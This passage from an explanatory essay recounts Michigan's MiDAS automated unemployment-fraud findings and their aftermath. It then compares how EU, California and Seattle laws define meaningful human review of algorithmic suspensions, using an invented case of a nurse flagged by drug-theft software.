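Even if employees had halved the error rate, it would still have been far too high for such severe penalties. If the agency had reversed 44 percent of all 62,784 decisions, about 27,600 would have been wrong, or nearly four for every five correct ones.

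The agency could also demand repayment of an overpayment without finding that the person had lied. A fraud finding added the fourfold penalty, so it needed strong evidence of intent, which neither a pay record nor an unanswered questionnaire could provide.

Some people contested decisions successfully, but appeals corrected few of the mistakes. Appeals resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7 percent of the total, and the state later reversed 70 percent of the decisions that nobody had appealed. In 2015 the agency withdrew about 8,500 cases from the judges due to hear them, and after re-examining 7,328 of them, staff had affirmed fraud in only 8 percent, according to FOX 17's *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (2015).

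The agency had financial reasons not to examine its fraud findings closely. Charette reports that suspected fraud rose fivefold after the system launched, and that the agency's income from fraud findings and fines grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in just over a year.

Employees who noticed the overall pattern eventually helped stop it. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, testified that the agency had ignored his advice against the rules for finding fraud, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, had the automated decisions switched off around August 2015, after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. The following month, the US Department of Labor told her that an automated system was not allowed to decide fraud. She replied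 that the agency had found no such limit in the federal rules.

### Refunds, lawsuits and a new system

The state announced the full review before it settled a federal lawsuit over the fraud findings in February 2017. By August the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, an average of about $470 for each reversed decision. The refunds are a poor measure of the harm, because in many cases the agency had never collected the penalty, and a refund did not undo what people had done to escape the debt. Cahoo filed for bankruptcy in September 2016. In January 2017 the agency went to court to stop the bankruptcy from cancelling her debt, citing her alleged fraud. About a month later it reversed the fraud finding.

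Cahoo, Cole, Davison, Mendyk and Pak also sued the contractors and several officials. The judge found strong evidence that MiDAS failed to meet basic requirements of fair procedure, but refused to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, partly because the amount of human input varied from case to case. In 2023 a divided appeals court sharply criticised the system but ruled that the agency's leaders should not have to face a jury (Ferguson, 2023, *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*).

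Bauserman's lawsuit against the state was more successful. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could seek damages for a violation of their right to fair procedure under the state constitution. The state later settled the case.

By the end of 2016, state law required an employee to verify a finding of fraud (FOX 17, 2016). According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, a state spokesman said that trained staff now decided every fraud case and contacted the claimant or employer if they needed more information. How much this review helps depends on how often staff contact claimants or employers.

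The new requirement did not end complaints. In Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021), a claimant named Christian said the agency had cleared her of fraud but was still taking nearly $300 from her benefits every two weeks for an old debt. A lawyer named Paris said her account was not unusual and that he heard every day from people with problems like those of the original scandal. If her account is right, stopping the deductions required someone to correct the collection records as well as the fraud finding.

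The agency kept using MiDAS during the pandemic, but in 2023 it called the technology "antiquated" and promised to replace it (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed*, 2023). In 2025 a judge ended a pause on collecting overpayments that had accompanied a separate lawsuit over pandemic benefits (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit*, 2025). In October 2026 Michigan and 13 other states sued the federal government for withdrawing several million dollars meant to improve unemployment systems (Hedin, *Michigan, 13 other states suing Trump administration over termination of unemployment funding*, 2026).

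The replacement, MiUI, went live on November 9, 2026. Briscoe (2026) reports in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* that state officials want it to automate routine work so that staff can focus more on complicated claims. The agency advertises "robust anti-fraud capabilities", but no error rate for them appears to have been published in the system's first month.

MiUI still sends questionnaires. Some workers may receive one about a late benefit report because the old system was down or because the schedule changed from every two weeks to every week. Daily Press' *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026) reports that the agency will review each case individually and expects to find that most reports were on time or excusably late. The agency should be able to check many of these cases against its own outage records, even if the worker never replies.

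## Laws that require a human decision or a human review

Michigan now requires an employee to verify every finding of unemployment fraud, but the employee can do so by telephoning the claimant or by clicking a button. Laws in the European Union, California and Seattle describe the human's part in more detail, but they differ in how much that person must do and what the worker can demand afterwards.

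An invented case helps to compare these laws. A hospital's drug-theft software gives a nurse a high risk score. Her manager opens the alert, reads the score and a summary of her withdrawals, and clicks "approve" two minutes later. The hospital suspends her without pay and tells her only that it has a concern about controlled drugs.

Users estimate that a proper check of the records takes at least 10 minutes even with good software, so this manager cannot have done one in two minutes. That is hardly ever enough time to rule out the innocent explanations and uphold a flag, though it can be enough to clear someone, for instance if the manager sees at once that a colleague charted the missing dose.

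| Law | Whom it protects | What the human must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Anyone facing a significant automated decision | Have a real influence on the decision | May 25, 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People affected by high-risk AI, including AI that monitors workers | Understand the system, watch for errors and be able to override it | December 2, 2027 |
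| California's rules on automated decision-making | Residents, including employees of larger for-profit businesses | Interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information and have authority to change the result | January 1, 2027, for businesses already using such technology |
| EU Platform Work Directive | People who work through platforms | Decide on every suspension or closure, and review it on request | December 2, 2026, through national laws |
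| Seattle's ordinance on account closures | App-based workers other than ride-hailing drivers | Investigate fairly and review the closure | January 1, 2025 |

### What counts as "solely" automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An unpaid suspension almost certainly has such an effect. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

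Whether Article 22 covers the nurse's suspension depends on the word "solely", which also weakens the US Energy Department's rule on polygraph results. In guidelines finalised in 2018, European data-protection regulators rejected the literal reading, under which one click by a manager would take her suspension outside the article. They wrote that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam appeal court took a similar view of Uber's two reviewers.

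Dutch guidance is now more specific. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) drew on court decisions, scientific literature and the experience of the authority's staff. It also quotes a complaint that having few precedents makes the task harder. According to PPC Land, the draft required assessors to have real power to overrule the algorithm and to do so when warranted. The authority published its final guidance in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that assessors must consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs.

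By that standard the nurse has a good case in the Netherlands, because her manager saw only a score and a summary of the log behind it. The GDPR also requires the hospital to demonstrate that it complied, and the software's records would show how long the alert was open. The hospital could reply that the manager knew the ward and the nurse, and had that knowledge in mind when clicking. The GDPR sets no minimum time for a review, so a court would have to decide whether to believe the manager.

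A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice offers a suspended employee another argument. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that banks use when they decide on loans. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If a hospital suspends nearly everyone with a high risk score, calculating that score could likewise count as an automated decision, even if a manager approves each suspension. But SCHUFA was a separate company supplying scores to others, and it is unclear whether courts would extend the reasoning to an employer that runs its own software.

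If the manager had spent an hour on the alert, read the patients' charts and still reached the wrong conclusion, the decision would no longer be solely automated, so the nurse would lose her right under Article 22 to give her side and contest it. She could still ask for her data, and employment law might give her a hearing, depending on the country. Even a careful reviewer who has only the records will uphold some false flags, and Article 22 gives workers no right to contest those decisions.

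In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to PPC Land, it would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and would state that an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could have made it. These changes would make it easier for the hospital to argue that its employment contract with the nurse makes automated suspensions necessary.

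Member states have resisted the proposal. It was absent from a draft of their first compromise text, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by the digital-rights network EDRi. They agreed on a common position in October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced, but they still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament. Existing rules remain fully in force until those talks end, according to the law firm NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus*.

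### The AI Act's trained overseer

The EU's AI Act covers some decisions that fall outside Article 22, because it applies even when a human makes the decision with the software's help. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that monitors workers' behaviour or informs decisions to dismiss them.

Article 14 mainly binds the company that builds the system. The company must design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 binds the employer, who must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must tell workers and their representatives before using the system. Both articles are written on the assumption that the employer will see the flag, unlike the EU rule that keeps a truck's built-in drowsiness data inside the vehicle.

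The nurse could argue that a manager with two minutes per alert lacks the necessary support. But the articles require that a person be able to override the software, without requiring that person to examine each case. A hospital could satisfy most of Article 26 by training its managers and giving them a "reject" button, even if they never use it. Making overseers aware of automation bias may not change much either, since clinicians in one experiment followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

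The Act is much stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. The user generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act does not require this for software that flags a nurse for suspected theft.

The Act may not cover her hospital's software, because its definition of AI is not meant to include programs that only follow rules written by people. A program that only checks whether the drug records balance might therefore not count as AI, even if it produces the same flag as a trained model, which would count. Many products combine written rules with a trained model.

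The nurse can't rely on either article in December 2026. Both were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an EU amending regulation that took effect on July 27 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the listed high-risk uses, which include employment, as the law firm Heuking (2026) confirms. As adopted in 2024, the Act also largely exempts systems already in use when the rules begin to apply, unless somebody changes their design significantly. A private hospital that installs its software before the rules apply might avoid the duties for years.

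The same amendments relaxed a duty that already applied. According to NautaDutilh, organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently, and now have to support their staff in developing that understanding. A hospital could probably meet the new duty by offering managers a course that doesn't cover how many flags are false.

### California's three conditions

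California has the most precise definition of human involvement. The board of the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) approved the rules unanimously on July 24, 2025, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope*. They apply to technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. For a person to count as involved, they must:

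- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output together with any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

The nurse's manager has the authority. The manager probably doesn't know how to interpret the score, because that arguably includes knowing that about 19 in 20 investigations that begin with such a flag end without a confirmed theft. The manager clearly doesn't meet the analysis requirement, because the patients' charts were relevant and nobody opened them. The hospital would therefore be using automated decision-making technology. It would have to give the nurse notice and, if she asked, explain how it used the technology in her case. It would also have to let her opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

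California's definition also avoids the AI Act's difficulty with simple programs. The CPPA refused a request to put artificial intelligence back into the definition, as its replies to public comments show (*FSOR Appendix B*). The rules apply to any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decisions, so a program that only balances drug records could be covered.

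The protection has two large gaps. The underlying privacy law covers only for-profit businesses above a certain size, so these rules don't protect a nurse at a non-profit or public hospital. Even at a covered hospital, as under Article 22, the employer doesn't have to give a nurse any of the rights that come with automated decisions if its reviewer meets all three conditions. The National Law Review describes human involvement as an exception that spares companies burdensome compliance work, and predicts that relatively senior people will do the reviewing. They would have the authority to reject a flag, but they might know less about the ward than a charge nurse and have less time to find out.

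### Human decisions about platform accounts

The Platform Work Directive avoids this trade-off because the worker keeps the right to an explanation and a review even when a human made the original decision. Suppose the nurse finds shifts through an app instead of being employed by the hospital, and the app closes her account after the flag. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) note in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that platform work has spread from deliveries and taxis to health and care.

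Under Article 10 of the directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must employ enough people to oversee its systems, give them the training and authority to override automated decisions, and protect them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. No other law in the comparison protects reviewers in this way. The protection matters because a manager who clears a worker suspected of theft takes a personal risk that a manager who approves the system's decision does not.

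Under Article 11, the platform must then give the nurse written reasons no later than the day the closure takes effect. She can talk to a contact person with the authority to deal with her case, and can ask for a review, which the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of the decision, or pay compensation if correction is no longer possible. Pa Edrissa Manjang, the Uber Eats courier, waited 139 days, much longer than either two-week limit.

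The directive does not define how much thought a human decision requires. Approving a decision after two minutes might satisfy Article 10, and the nurse would then have to rely on the review. It is also unclear how the directive applies when the flag comes from someone else's software. Her right to reasons covers decisions that an automated system took or supported, and the app's operator could argue that it had only responded to a complaint from the hospital.

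In most of the EU she can't yet use these rights. Member states had to write the directive into national law by December 2, 2026. Two days later, Haász (2026) reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had done so in time, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, did not count Lithuania and reported that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that unions warn some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws.

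If a country misses the deadline for putting a directive into national law, a worker there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, though national courts should interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can also take late governments to court. Simet and Bacciarelli point out that in 2025 the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a directive on whistleblowers.

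Of the five laws, only Seattle's ordinance sets a standard of proof. A company that closes an app-based worker's account must have investigated fairly and must be able to show that the worker more likely than not broke a reasonable rule, the legal test called "preponderance of the evidence". It must also give the worker the records it relied on.

A drug-theft flag falls far short of this. If a flagged person has a 5 percent chance of being a thief, the odds are 1 to 19, so the investigator would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio above 19 to pass 50 percent. The better of the two hypothetical reviewers described earlier provides a ratio of 9, so a flag upheld by that reviewer would have only a 32 percent chance of being correct.

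The ordinance normally requires 14 days' notice, but a company can close an account immediately for egregious misconduct, which includes intentionally causing economic harm. Someone accused of theft or fraud is therefore likely to lose the notice period before anyone has tested the accusation. A nurse employed by a hospital has no rights under the ordinance, and it is uncertain whether the ordinance covers apps that fill hospital shifts.

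### What regulators have enforced

In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €825 million, the largest fine yet for breaking Article 22. Sterling ranks it second among all GDPR fines, behind the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. PPC Land calculates that Uber's fine is about 1.85 percent of its worldwide turnover, a little under half of the maximum. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published in October, lists breaches of Article 22 and of the duty to inform drivers, and notes that no court has yet given a final decision on the appeal.

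The fine shows that automating suspensions can be very expensive, but it is of limited help to the nurse, because the authority found that no human had taken part in Uber's decisions and so didn't have to decide how much human involvement is enough. Other recent cases under Article 22 have mostly concerned credit. PPC Land lists an Austrian ruling against automated credit scores in September 2025 and a Berlin judgment of August 2026 against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers. No European regulator appears to have fined an employer because a manager approved a flag too quickly.

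Enforcement is also slow and rare. The conduct for which the Dutch authority fined Uber ended in 2022. According to PPC Land, the Netherlands imposed fines in 0.03 percent of its data-protection cases between 2018 and 2023. An analysis in May 2026 found that close to 40 percent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced across Europe had been annulled by courts or was being contested by companies. None of the money goes to the people the software suspended. A hospital's lawyer could reasonably conclude that a quick human approval carries little legal risk.

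### Ben Green's argument against human oversight

Ben Green, a technology-policy researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that such laws can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some demand "meaningful" human input. His argument has roughly these steps:

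1. These policies allow governments to use algorithms that make serious mistakes, on the understanding that a person will catch the mistakes.
2. People cannot reliably do this. They tend to follow wrong advice, they are poor at telling good outputs from bad ones, and when they overrule an algorithm they often make the decision worse.
3. The policies therefore leave people exposed to many of the algorithm's mistakes.
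4. The policies nonetheless make the algorithm look safe to adopt, and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to whoever approved the output.
5. Requiring human oversight therefore legitimises flawed algorithms without fixing them.

The second step is too strong as a general claim, because reviewers in the experiments described earlier cleared from 23 percent to more than 90 percent of false alarms. But the step fits the nurse's manager well, because someone who glances at a summary of the record behind the flag has little chance of noticing that the flag is wrong.

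The conclusion can hold even if reviewers catch some of the errors, because much depends on what would happen without the requirement. In the earlier example, 965 of the 1,000 flags are false, and a reviewer who clears 60 percent of the false ones leaves 386 innocent people under suspicion. If the hospital would have used the software anyway, the reviewer has reduced that number from 965. If it bought the software only because a human would check the flags, the requirement has helped to put those 386 people under suspicion.

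The claim that such rules lead organisations to adopt more algorithms is the least tested part of the argument. There is better evidence that a nominal reviewer can help a company in a dispute, since Uber's two reviewers satisfied a lower court, though not the appeal court. Article 22 and the California rules also give employers an incentive to involve a human, because doing so frees them from other duties.

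Green would shift the burden to the institution by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Green wrote about governments. A private hospital has no equivalent procedure, but its board could demand the same evidence before buying theft-detection software.

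### Giving the human a defined job

Crootof, Kaminski and Price also think that lawmakers often add a human to a system without considering whether the person can help. But in *Humans in the Loop* they conclude instead that the law should specify what the human is for and then give that person what the job requires. They point to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, whose regulators have long treated the operator and the machine as one system.

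Their list of roles shows a limit of Green's second step, which is mainly about correcting mistakes. A human reviewer can be useful even if they are no better than the software at detecting theft. Somebody who meets the nurse, explains the accusation and listens to her answer treats her with respect. A manager who must write down reasons before suspending anyone slows the process, which may by itself stop some weak cases.

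The manager's roles of protecting staff from wrongful accusations and answering for missed thefts can also conflict. If the hospital will blame the manager for every thief who stays on the ward, the manager has a reason to uphold false flags. On this point the Platform Work Directive is the best of the five laws, because it separates the decision, the explanation and the review, and protects staff who overrule the software. It doesn't require a different person for each task, though, so a platform might ask the original decision-maker to review the closure.

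Green could fairly reply that a manager with a clear job, a training course and half an hour per alert may still fail to notice mistakes. A hospital can partly check this from its own records. If at most 35 of 1,000 flags are correct and the managers uphold 950, at least 915 of the flags they upheld are false. The hospital can then tell that its reviewers catch few of the detector's mistakes, even without knowing which employees are innocent. A low approval rate would be harder to interpret, since careless managers can also dismiss flags without reading them.

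None of the five laws requires an employer to publish such figures. The directive comes closest, requiring platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. Under Green's proposal, the software would stay off until someone had tested the reviewers. Crootof and colleagues would instead decide case by case, based on the setting and the human's role. In a hospital, waiting for such tests would spare innocent nurses some false accusations but might leave a thief on the ward for longer.
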